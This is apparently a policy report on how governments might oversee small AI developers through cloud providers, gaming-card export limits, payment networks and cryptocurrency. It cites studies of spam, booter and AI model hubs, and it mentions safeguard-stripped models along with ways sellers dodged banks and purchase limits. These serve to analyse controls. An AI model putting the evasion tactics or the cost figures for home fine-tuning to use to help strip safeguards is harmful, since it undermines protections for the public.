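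Providers also don't know what their competitors' customers are doing. If a collective split its work among several providers, each might see a small, ordinary account, and only a central office that received reports from all of them could add the accounts together. Banks in many countries already report large cash transactions to such an office. A similar office for computing power could identify a collective that was assembling thousands of chips, but it would receive a vast number of reports if it tried to track everyone who rented eight chips.

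A serious weakness of the 2024 proposal was that developers could avoid it by using independent foreign clouds, since it bound only American providers and their resellers. The November rule reaches much further because it covers American chips in any company's data centre. Neither covers a Chinese cloud that uses Chinese chips. Chinese law requires internet companies to verify their users' identities, so such a provider might well know who a foreign developer was, but it would have little reason to tell the American government. Developers can also rent graphics cards from private individuals, who are harder to supervise than a cloud company.

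### The cost to lawful users

Renting eight H100s for three hours costs about $62 at $2.60 per chip-hour. If the provider keeps a fifth of that as profit, it earns about $12, so a $30 identity check would cost more than the profit from a customer's first two jobs. The provider would eventually recover the cost from repeat customers, but it would lose money on a student who ran only one experiment.

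Among other objections to the 2024 proposal, cloud companies and their trade groups warned that foreign customers would choose non-American providers to avoid handing over identity documents. Egan and Heim had anticipated this problem and proposed coordinating with other countries and exempting small customers. Their approach suits their aim of overseeing the most advanced models, but it doesn't help a government worried about small developers, because the exemption would cover nearly all of them.

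Privacy was another concern. Providers already hold names and card details for billing, but a verified passport is more sensitive than a billing address, and a store of passports would attract thieves. Critics also doubted that identity checks would stop criminals, who can use stolen or borrowed identities. The proposal partly acknowledged these doubts by offering an exemption to providers that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. Applying that approach to small AI developers would be difficult, since the provider would need to know what abusive fine-tuning looks like.

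The companies also complained that they could not tell which models "could" help with a cyberattack. The November rule avoids this problem by using a number that any operator can calculate, but customers can also use it to see how much they can rent before anyone questions them.

Keeping records may be more useful here than refusing customers, as it was with terrorist financing. If the police already had a reason to investigate the person behind a prolific account on a model hub, a cloud provider's billing records might contain a name that the hub did not have. This would work only if the developer had rented computing power and paid for it by a traceable method.

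## Consumer and secondhand graphics cards

A developer who owns a graphics card can fine-tune a small model at home, and no cloud provider will have a record of it. Makers shipped 12.5 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market analyst Peddie (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). At that rate they would ship about 50 million a year, mostly to gamers. Nvidia made 92% of the cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot.

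### Why a gaming card can do AI work

A graphics card draws a game by calculating the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, so it does thousands of small calculations at once. A neural network needs similar hardware because it mostly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers. Nvidia's gaming cards also have tensor cores, circuits designed to multiply small grids in a single step.

The table compares four gaming cards with the H100. The gaming-card figures come from Nvidia's technical guide to its current cards. The values for TPP, the measure of chip speed used in US export rules, are calculated from the speeds in that guide.

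| Card | Memory | Training speed, trillion operations a second | TPP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 24 GB | 71 | 2,300 | 350 W |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 24 GB | 165 | 5,300 | 450 W |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | 16 GB | 113 | 3,600 | 360 W |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | 210 | 6,700 | 575 W |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 990 | 15,800 | 700 W |

The RTX 5090 trains at about a fifth of the H100's speed, but its memory is usually the tighter limit. A card has to read all of a simple model's weights to produce each token. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 gigabytes a second from its own memory, so it could produce at most about 450 tokens a second with a 4-gigabyte model. If a model doesn't fit on the card, the computer has to keep part of it in main memory, which is often about twenty times slower.

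Training takes much more memory than running a model. For each parameter, the computer typically stores the weight, the latest correction to it and some running averages, about 16 bytes in all. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, four times what an RTX 5090 has. Fine-tuners reduce this with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If they also compress the original weights, they can fine-tune the model on one card.

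Larger jobs need several cards that exchange data with each other. An RTX 5090 does this through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at up to about 128 gigabytes a second counting both directions. A current data-centre chip can exchange 1,800 gigabytes a second by the same measure, and Nvidia links 72 of these chips to work as one unit (Nvidia, 2025). Two computers on a fast home network can exchange only about 2.5 gigabytes a second.

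Electricity is a limit too. An ordinary American wall socket supplies at most 1,800 watts, enough for two RTX 5090s and the rest of the computer.

### Which gaming cards the United States restricts

US rules restrict sales to China of any chip with a TPP above 4,800, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. The measure uses a card's fastest mode, which for the RTX 5090 is 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

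838 × 8 ≈ 6,700

The RTX 4090 is about 10% over the limit and the RTX 5080 is 25% under it. The October 2023 rule included an exemption for consumer chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*), but Nvidia still listed the RTX 4090 as needing a licence.

That requirement covered China and many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing of May 2026. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) relaxed some controls on the Emirates in July but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad.

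The November 2026 rule may extend these limits to the fastest gaming cards in Malaysia, Brazil and the three other countries it added. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers two export categories. TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* reported that Nvidia, describing the controls in 2023, placed the RTX 4090 in the same categories. An exception for consumer products might still apply. A private buyer in the United States, Japan or most of Europe needs no licence.

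Nvidia made slower cards for China, including the RTX 5090 D v2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and firmware (built-in software) that limits its AI speed. In May 2026 Chinese customs barred that card without explanation, according to Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China*. Chinese buyers can still get the RTX 5080 legally, and some have bought smuggled RTX 5090s, for which Peddie cites a price of ¥91,999 (roughly $13,000), about three times the median American price that June.

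The 4,800 limit will probably cover a growing number of ordinary gaming cards. A successor to the RTX 5080 that was a third faster would reach it, and Nvidia warns investors in its filing that controls may affect more gaming products as performance rises.

### Shops, used cards and rented cards

A shop that sells a graphics card needs payment and perhaps a delivery address, but it has no reason to ask what the card is for. A private seller who takes cash may not learn the buyer's name. Nvidia acknowledges in its filing that it has no physical control over its products after sale and relies on customers and partners to follow the export rules.

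Used graphics cards lose little of their usefulness for AI. The RTX 3090 is six years old but has as much memory as the RTX 4090. A small fine-tuning job that takes an evening on a new card might take a weekend on an old one.

Data centres also sell chips they no longer need, and hobbyists have long bought older models that fit an ordinary computer. Newer chips will be harder to reuse at home, because many H100s are installed in eight-chip servers that draw around 10 kilowatts, and the latest chips come in liquid-cooled racks of 72. Most hobbyists could not run an old eight-chip server, though a small company with a suitable room could.

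People can also rent cards from private owners through marketplaces such as Vast.ai, which by its own count had more than 17,000 graphics processors from 1,400 owners in June 2026. The owners range from hobbyists with a single RTX 4090 to companies with racks of H100s. Vast.ai checks owners more closely than renters. Owners must verify their identity and sign an agreement before listing a machine, according to its page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. Renters have to verify an email address and add credit by card or cryptocurrency.

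A government could pressure Vast.ai much as it would a cloud company, and Vast.ai could ask renters for the same documents it already asks of owners. That would close a convenient route for anonymous developers, but 17,000 processors are only about 0.14% of the number of graphics cards that makers ship in a quarter. A developer turned away by Vast.ai could buy a used card instead.

These marketplaces suit jobs that fit on one machine. Machines in different homes can communicate only over the public internet, which is far too slow for ordinary large-scale training.

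### Training on 100 gaming cards

Suppose a small group buys 100 RTX 5090s and gets 40% of their top speed in practice. In one day the cards would perform:

100 × (2.1 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁰ operations

| Training job | Operations | Time on 100 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier example of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 10 minutes |
| A small model from scratch | 10²² | 2 weeks |
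| Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) | about 7 × 10²³ | 2.7 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 22 years |
| A larger model from scratch | 10²⁵ | 38 years |

A single card could do the fine-tuning job in about 16 hours.

The two-week run would be a poor use of the cards, because the group could download a better model for free. The run could train a model with 9 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion.

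The 40% figure is also optimistic because the computers have to combine their corrections to the weights after each training step. For this model, the corrections come to about 18 gigabytes, which takes at least 14 seconds to send over a fast home network, while the calculations in a step might take only about 25 seconds. Some projects that spread training over volunteers' machines exchange data far less often, which reduces this delay but does not add computing power.

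RTX 5090s cost $8,500 each on Amazon in October 2026, so the 100 cards alone would cost $850,000. Renting H100s for the same 10²² operations would take about 6,900 chip-hours and cost about $18,000 at $2.60 an hour. The group could resell its cards afterwards, but buying them would make sense only if it planned many more runs or cloud companies had refused to serve it. Customer checks at cloud companies could therefore make a run of this size far more expensive, even though gaming cards remain on sale.

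### Running GLM-5.3 at home

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model with about 753 billion parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai released its weights on 28 August 2026, two weeks after announcing the model, because it had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. The most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*:

217 ÷ 32 ≈ 6.8, or seven RTX 5090s

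Seven cards would have 7 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. They would draw about 4 kilowatts and cost about $60,000 at the October price. The version that fits on seven cards performs noticeably worse than the original. A version compressed to about four bits per parameter takes up 467 gigabytes and needs 15 cards, and the uncompressed model takes up 1,508 gigabytes and needs 48.

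Other desktop hardware can run the same model with fewer parts. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 but has 96 gigabytes of memory, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, so three could hold the smallest version. Apple sells a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes for a little over €10,000, and Cornelißen calculates that it has barely enough memory to load the 467-gigabyte version. A limit on gaming cards alone would not cover a cheaper way to run the model.

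Cornelißen doubts that GLM-5.3 helps attackers as much as its test scores suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could also pay $20 for access to a commercial model. But the commercial model's maker could cut off an attacker's access.

### What small owners have achieved

People who own only a few cards have mostly modified existing models. Many of the safeguard-stripped models in the 10a Labs data are small enough to run on one gaming card, though the data do not include what hardware people used. The free tool that appeared in November 2025 edits a model's weights without ordinary training. According to its documentation, this took about 45 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090.

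Adding a skill is harder than removing a refusal, but it can also take little compute. In *s1*, a January 2025 paper, a Stanford-led team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked problems. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and roughly doubled the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest. Going by speed alone, one RTX 5090 would need about 33 hours, but it would also need a memory-saving method that might give weaker results. The team also depended on Google, whose model had written the worked answers.

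Further training can greatly improve an existing model. GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, yet Z.ai reported that its score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai has specialist staff and far more computing power than a hobbyist, so this is weak evidence about what one person could do at home. But it suggests that a well-funded small company might make an open model considerably more dangerous without training a new one from scratch.

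### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the AI industry's demand for memory chips made them scarce, and gaming card prices rose sharply. Nvidia had launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported a median price of $4,299 in June 2026 and a lowest price of $5,199 in early September. By mid-September the large online shops had run out, and third-party sellers on their sites were asking $6,500 to $9,500.

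In Germany the cheapest RTX 5090 cost more than €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) reports that the RTX 5080, which has a list price of $999, reached $2,000 in October. Prices of cheaper cards also rose, and in Japan the mid-range RTX 5060 Ti had the largest increase of its generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan*.

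The graphics card shortage may last a while. An Nvidia executive reportedly denied rumours that the company had stopped making the RTX 5090, but Nvidia had reportedly put an improved series of cards on hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

The shortage is a rough test of what would happen if a government made gaming cards scarce. The price of the best card more than quadrupled, an increase few governments would deliberately cause. People who already owned a card could keep using it, so the shortage mainly hurt newcomers and anyone who wanted more memory.

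The higher price also made renting more attractive. Excluding electricity, an RTX 5090 at $1,999 costs as much as renting the same computing power on H100s continuously for about five months. At $8,500, it costs as much as renting for about 21 months. Someone who fine-tunes a model once a week would never use a card for that many hours. Expensive cards therefore push small developers towards cloud companies and marketplaces, which governments can pressure more easily than private owners.

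It is unknown whether small developers produced fewer models, because the 10a Labs count ended in early March 2026, before the steepest price rises. Card sales had not fallen by the summer, and shipments in the second quarter were 10% higher than in the first. Peddie thinks people hurried to buy before prices rose further. A government that announced future limits on card sales could expect a similar rush.

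### Registration, built-in limits and bulk sales

A government could require owners to register their cards, as many countries do with cars. Police investigating a developer could then check what hardware the person had, and the register might reveal someone collecting hundreds of cards. But it would also cover a huge number of lawful owners. If each of the 1,055 accounts in the 10a Labs study belonged to someone who bought one card this year, the register would contain about 47,000 other new cards for each of theirs. Cards already in use would be missing unless their owners came forward, and private sales would soon make many entries wrong. Police would also learn almost nothing from the register about what people do with their gaming cards.

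Limits built into the hardware would remove the need to track owners. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed location checks for export-controlled chips, a category that includes the fastest gaming cards. Researchers at RAND suggested in 2024 designing chips to exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, which would stop buyers from combining many of them into a large cluster. Nvidia already limits its gaming cards for commercial reasons. The RTX 5090, for example, does the more precise arithmetic used in training at half the speed of its less precise mode.

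A limit on linking cards could hinder the group with 100 of them without affecting most gamers. It would not prevent fine-tuning on a single card, and a limit strict enough to do so would damage games, because Nvidia's cards use AI to draw the picture and one feature trains small neural networks during play. Reducing the cards' memory would not help either, because many games need more memory than a small compressed model does.

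Owners also have a strong incentive to defeat such limits. In 2021 Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which its RTX 3060 could mine cryptocurrency, to leave more cards for gamers. It then accidentally released software that removed the limit, and in 2022 a mining company published a way around the limit on later cards. Chinese workshops have rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. Nvidia objects that tracking and remote-disabling features could create security weaknesses and put off customers. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but Chinese officials questioned the safety of its H20 chip after American legislators proposed such features.

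Controls on bulk sales would affect far fewer people. Shops could verify the identity of anyone who bought more than, say, 20 high-end cards in a year and report the purchases, much as chemical suppliers report unusual orders of ingredients for explosives. Animation studios, universities and gaming cafés also place large orders, but they can usually explain them and have little reason to hide their identity.

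A buyer could split the order among several shops or friends, or buy used cards. During the graphics-card shortage of 2020 and 2021, many shops limited each customer to one card, and resellers got around this with automated purchases and multiple accounts. A central reporting office would catch some buyers who split their orders but would have no record of private sales. Bulk-sale controls would also achieve little on their own, because a group that could not buy 100 cards could still rent the same computing power for $18,000 unless cloud companies checked their customers too.

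## Card networks and payment processors

A developer can buy a used graphics card with cash and stay anonymous, but one who sells access to a model usually needs to accept card payments. This requires an account with a bank or payment company, which will want to know who the developer is and what they sell. The banks depend on Visa and Mastercard, the two networks that reach most online customers in Western countries.

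### How a card payment works

Suppose a customer pays $20 for a month's access to an AI model. The seller's payment processor sends the card details and the price to the seller's acquiring bank. The acquiring bank passes the request through Visa's or Mastercard's network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. If the issuing bank approves the payment, it sets aside the $20 and sends its approval back by the same route, usually within seconds. The money moves later, often after about a day.

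The issuing bank can refuse a payment because of the seller's bank, country or merchant category code (a four-digit number for the type of business). The processor or the acquiring bank can close the seller's account, which stops all card payments through it. The network has no contract with most sellers, but it can fine their banks.

Many small sellers take card payments through a company such as Stripe, which collects money for them and others under its own agreement with an acquiring bank. This is quicker than opening their own account with a bank, but the sellers then have to follow the company's rules as well as the bank's and the card network's.

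Acquiring banks are cautious because they have to refund customers who dispute a payment if the seller has disappeared. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe what this costs sellers. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale in fees, while a business that banks consider high-risk, such as an online pharmacy, might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months. If the seller takes $1 million a month and the bank waits six months, it holds:

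0.1 × $1 million × 6 = $600,000

The seller can lose all of this if someone complains that the business is criminal.

### Complaints, fines and the list of terminated merchants

Visa's and Mastercard's contracts with banks forbid merchants to sell anything that is illegal in the customer's country, according to Krebs on Security (2012). When a network accepts a complaint, it warns the merchant's bank of the complaint and the possible fine. The bank investigates and may contest the complaint. If it doesn't contest it, the bank must prevent further sales of that kind or pay fines that rise with each violation. A bank that keeps allowing such sales can lose the right to open any merchant accounts.

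In June 2011, Visa raised these fines and classified online pharmacies as high-risk. A bank that wanted to take on new high-risk online merchants now needed $100 million in equity capital, which ruled out some of the small banks most willing to serve them.

Mastercard also runs a database called MATCH, where banks list merchants whose accounts they have closed for reasons such as fraud, illegal sales or too many disputed payments. Each entry lasts five years. Banks must check the database before they accept a new merchant. They may still accept a listed merchant, but many won't. A merchant who thinks an entry is wrong generally has to persuade the bank that added it to remove it.

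### How few banks served spammers

The best evidence on how much leverage this gives comes from the spam business of the early 2010s, when anonymous sellers advertised drugs, fake watches and counterfeit software by email. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (*Click Trajectories*, 2011) collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced more than a third of them to 45 sales programmes, which ran the online shops and paid spammers a commission.

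They then tried to buy from each major programme. They attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 were approved. The card issuer told them which bank had requested each payment. There were only 13 of these acquiring banks, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam.

That percentage is a share of spam volume, so the three banks' share of sales may have been different. Levchenko and colleagues also assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, and their purchases confirmed this with two exceptions.

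Spammers could replace their other suppliers much more easily than their banks and payment companies. A new web address cost under $1 and thousands of companies rented out servers, but the quickest payment company the researchers could find took at least five days to open an account. In four months of further purchases, the researchers saw only one new bank.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that complaining to each acquiring bank would work fast enough. They suggested that American issuing banks refuse certain types of payment to the few banks that served spammers. A few test purchases could keep the list of those banks up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. American issuing banks had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

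### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Companies whose brands were copied tried the slower method. They bought something from a shop, used the payment to identify its merchant account and complained to the card network. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes for about two years, made 429 successful purchases and obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. They recorded when a merchant account stopped being used and what happened when they next tried to buy from the same programme.

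| Next purchase from the programme | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

An account usually went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. Most programmes then moved to another bank, and far fewer stopped selling. Of the 33 that moved, 13 used an account the researchers had seen before, so those 13 probably had a backup ready.

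After a complaint, the researchers made no further successful purchase in 6 of 16 software cases (38%) but only 4 of 32 pharmacy cases (13%). The pharmacy figure is lower than the 18% for pharmacy accounts that closed without a known complaint. The samples are small, and some sellers may have rejected the researchers as suspected investigators while still serving real customers.

The software complaints worked better because they covered every programme and continued each time a seller opened a new account. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, names Microsoft as the company that began the complaints in November 2011. That month one programme told its spammers that its accounts had suddenly been frozen, and another closed while it looked for a new bank. By about the end of January, a member of a Russian-language forum had reported that all such programmes had closed.

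At least two programmes survived and kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so the programmes went on selling counterfeits of other companies' software.

Some pharmacies also adapted by asking customers for identity documents, which made test purchases harder but drove away real buyers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other pharmacies gave their bank a false merchant category code. The share of pharmacy payments with a wrong code rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. By 2016, dishonest payment companies were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016).

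A test purchase cost the brand owners tens of dollars, while a seller who had to change banks often risked losing more than $1 million in withheld revenue. But the brand owners had to keep complaining for as long as the sellers kept opening accounts.

### Civitai and Tensor.Art

Civitai is a hub for AI models that make images and video. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it, and it sells credits called Buzz, which customers spend on generating images. The news site 404 Media repeatedly showed that people used Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Stripe once handled Civitai's payments despite Stripe's published rule against adult content, 404 Media reported. In August 2024 the hub moved its payments to another company, according to Civitai's *Paddle* (2024).

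According to Civitai (2025), the dispute began in January 2025, when payment companies told the hub to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. The payment companies do not seem to have published their own account.

Civitai tried to satisfy the payment companies with narrower bans. It prohibited depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators earning money from it. According to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company had to detect several new types of content for the payment companies in April, and its new moderation software was doing so within hours.

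These concessions did not keep Civitai's payment processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced that the processor would stop serving it three days later, and the processor left a day early. Some users asked why the company did not then reverse its bans. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that other processors would not begin talks unless the bans were in place.

Payment companies continued to influence Civitai's rules after it lost card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai announced a ban on models of real people on 23 May, partly citing new American and European laws, and told users that specialist payment companies also required the change and that Civitai had to complete it within the week.

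The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Civitai stayed open by selling gift cards and accepting cryptocurrency. In October it regained card payments through Stripe, but only on a separate site, Civitai Green, which excluded adult content. It had gone almost five months without ordinary card payments, whereas many spammers had a second merchant account ready. A company that tells banks the truth about what it sells may take much longer to replace a processor than one that lies.

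Stripe's return also affected users who paid nothing. They can earn some free Buzz by taking part in the site, but from October they could no longer spend it on adult images. Civitai called the change essential for accepting cards. Users could still spend free Buzz on training their own models, because Civitai classed training as safe for work regardless of what the model might later produce.

In April 2026 Civitai made civitai.com safe for work and moved mature content to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. The mature site accepts only cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a page from Civitai's competitor Sogni.

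The two sites still share much of their content. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a November update that lets creators give a model a different title, description and cover image on each site. Software checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but both listings link to the same files. Fifteen months after the payment companies demanded the removal of all adult content, Civitai had moved it to another site. The ban on models of real people went further. In November 2025 the company was still using software to detect celebrities' likenesses.

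Some creators could have taken their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a feature that imported models from Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July 2025 Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, and switched off the import feature. The company told users that the controversy over real people on Civitai had affected it through this feature, and it cited mandatory requirements from credit card organisations (404 Media, 2025). Tensor.Art also needed to take cards, so creators who moved there still faced the card companies' rules. Models that both sites banned have nonetheless reappeared elsewhere.

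### Steam and itch.io

The same month, payment companies' demands affected thousands of video games. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, published an open letter to payment companies about games on Steam and itch.io that depicted rape, incest and child abuse. Steam is the largest online shop for PC games. Its owner, Valve, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed some games.

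Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, went much further and hid a large volume of its adult games from search after pressure from Stripe and PayPal, according to 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* and other reports. People who already owned a hidden game could usually still download it, according to GosuGamers (2025), but new customers could not find it.

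Itch.io said it acted so broadly because it had more than 2 million product pages and could not trust developers to label their own games accurately. At two minutes per page, checking them all would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. Hiding every page labelled as adult was much faster, but it also hid lawful games that Collective Shout had not complained about.

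The shop also had much more at stake than its income from adult games, because losing Stripe or PayPal could have stopped payments to every developer who used it. Suppose a shop earns $1 million a year from adult games and $9 million from everything else. If it thinks keeping the adult games carries more than a 10% chance of losing all card payments for a year, it should remove them, even if it believes they are all legal.

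The companies disagreed about who was responsible. Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the payment processors and their acquiring banks but not to Valve, despite Valve's request for direct contact. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Stripe attributed its limits on adult content to its banking partners.

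These statements can all be accurate. A network can write a vague rule without judging any particular game, and a bank that fears a fine will read the rule broadly. The processor and the shop have the same reason to be stricter than the rule may require. The developer of a hidden game had an agreement only with the shop, so it had no obvious way to challenge a decision that a bank or processor had effectively made.

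On 31 July, itch.io began making free adult games searchable again. It said it would bring back paid games gradually while it kept negotiating with payment companies. In the meantime, it stopped using Stripe for adult content and looked for another processor.

Players and developers also complained to Visa and Mastercard in large numbers. A network has less reason to be strict if lawful customers object as loudly as campaigners do, because strictness no longer keeps it out of trouble. Laws against debanking, which penalise banks for dropping lawful customers, could have a similar effect.

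### Paid services, hubs and free models

Card companies have the most leverage over businesses such as Venice.ai, which sells subscriptions to uncensored models. If Venice lost its merchant account, it would have to persuade its customers to pay in a less familiar way. It could still run its models, but might not be able to pay for the computing for long.

A pseudonymous seller who takes cards is also easier to identify than one who gives models away. An investigator could buy a month's access for perhaps $20 and learn which bank received the money. That bank or its processor should have the account holder's identity documents, which the police could request through the courts. The method would fail if the seller used someone else's account, as some of the spammers did. One counterfeit software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

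Most diffuse developers sell nothing. A hobbyist who publishes a safeguard-stripped model for free has no merchant account to lose, and neither do the community accounts that repackage it. Itch.io shows how much payment matters, because the shop could list the same kind of games again when they were free and no card was involved.

Card companies can still affect free models, because the hubs that host them often have paying customers. To keep selling Buzz, Civitai restricted models that people could download for free. Hugging Face sells subscriptions and computing power, so card companies could make similar demands of it. It could probably resist them more easily than Civitai, since its large business customers can pay by bank transfer, but it might not think a free upload is worth a dispute.

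A demand of this kind would need a clear rule. Microsoft could point to a counterfeit copy of its software, and Civitai could recognise a model built to imitate a named actress. Language models stripped of their safeguards are harder to recognise. The card networks could say that such models damage their brands, as the processors reportedly did with Valve's games, but banks would then have to guess which models the rule covered. Hubs could search model names for words such as "uncensored", but uploaders would soon stop using those words.

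A spammer needed a bank to pay the people who sent his email, but an unpaid hobbyist could carry on even if the hub removed his models.

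## Cryptocurrency as a substitute for cards and banks

A seller who can no longer accept cards can ask customers to pay in cryptocurrency. Coins such as Bitcoin move between wallets, which anyone can create without a bank. Thousands of computers keep a shared public record of the payments, called a blockchain, and no company can close a wallet. But most customers start with ordinary money and most sellers eventually need it, so both usually have to use a regulated company to exchange one for the other.

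### From the buyer's money to the seller's

Suppose a customer wants to pay $20 for a month's access to an AI model. She first buys coins, usually from an exchange or a specialist seller, which has become fairly easy. In August 2026, the coin seller MoonPay began letting eligible Americans pay from their balance in the payment app Cash App (Faridi, 2026, *MoonPay Now Supports Cash App As Digital Payments Method*).

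She then sends the coins to the seller's wallet, which requires no company. The seller can run a payment page with free software such as BTCPay Server. Nobody can close that page the way a bank can close a merchant account, but the seller has to keep it secure. In November 2026, BTCPay told users to shut off their servers after reports of an attack, according to PYMNTS's *BTCPay Warns of Attacks on Crypto Payment Servers* (2026).

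Finally, the seller has to spend the coins. An exchange will swap them for dollars and send the money to a bank account. Some companies offer payment cards that draw on a balance of stablecoins. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Cards Turn Crypto’s Last Mile Into a Payments Infrastructure Business* (2026) describes these stablecoins as another source of funds within the existing payment system. A seller with such a card therefore still depends on the company that issued it.

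| Step | Regulated firm usually involved | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer gets coins | Exchange or coin seller | Buy from a private person |
| Buyer pays seller | None, or a crypto payment company | Run a payment server |
| Seller keeps coins | None for Bitcoin, the issuer for a stablecoin | Keep Bitcoin |
| Seller spends coins | Exchange or card issuer | Pay suppliers in coins |

AI developers can avoid converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money more easily than most sellers, because computing is often their largest expense and some suppliers accept cryptocurrency. The rental marketplace Vast.ai accepts it, and the cloud company Vultr accepts it through the payment firm BitPay. Regulators could still press BitPay to refuse particular customers.

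### An attack-for-hire service without PayPal

The best evidence on how many customers will switch to cryptocurrency comes from vDOS, a "booter" service. Its customers paid $5 to $300 for a subscription that let them flood a website with traffic until it went offline. *Booted*, a 2017 study by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analysed a leaked copy of the vDOS database, which showed more than $597,000 in revenue over two years.

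Researchers had posed as customers of vDOS and similar services to find the services' PayPal accounts, and PayPal then began seizing the accounts and their balances. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes the study's figures for August 2015, when the loss of PayPal began to hurt vDOS. The Bitcoin amounts and totals below follow from those figures.

| Monthly revenue | Average of previous five months | August 2015 |
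|---|---|---|
| PayPal | $28,523 | $16,065 |
| Bitcoin | about $9,000 | about $15,300 |
| Total | about $37,500 | about $31,400 |

The extra Bitcoin payments replaced about half of the lost PayPal revenue that month. In September vDOS took $18,167 through other payment companies, but most of these arrangements soon ended, probably because the companies learned what vDOS was selling. By June 2016 the arrangements brought in only $1,700, and in July all of vDOS's revenue came in Bitcoin.

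In its last full month of data, vDOS earned just over $20,000, down from a peak of more than $42,000 just before PayPal acted. If almost all of the $20,000 was Bitcoin, Bitcoin revenue had roughly doubled but replaced only about two-fifths of the old PayPal revenue. Attacks fell from almost 100,000 a month to almost 60,000. Most PayPal customers left and did not return. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy) also found that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

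The revenue figures cover one business with no comparison group, so some of the decline may have had other causes. The owners also lost less than the figures suggest, since PayPal sometimes froze their money before they could withdraw it.

Other booters had similar trouble. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) compared the share of registered users who went on to pay. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, 176 of 12,935 users (1.4%) paid in the first two weeks. The rates were 15% and 23% at two services that took PayPal at least some of the time. Many people may have registered at Lizard Stresser out of curiosity, because its owners had just made headlines by attacking the PlayStation and Xbox networks. But one would-be customer complained, "I don't have bitcoins," and 42 of the service's 225 support requests were about paying by PayPal.

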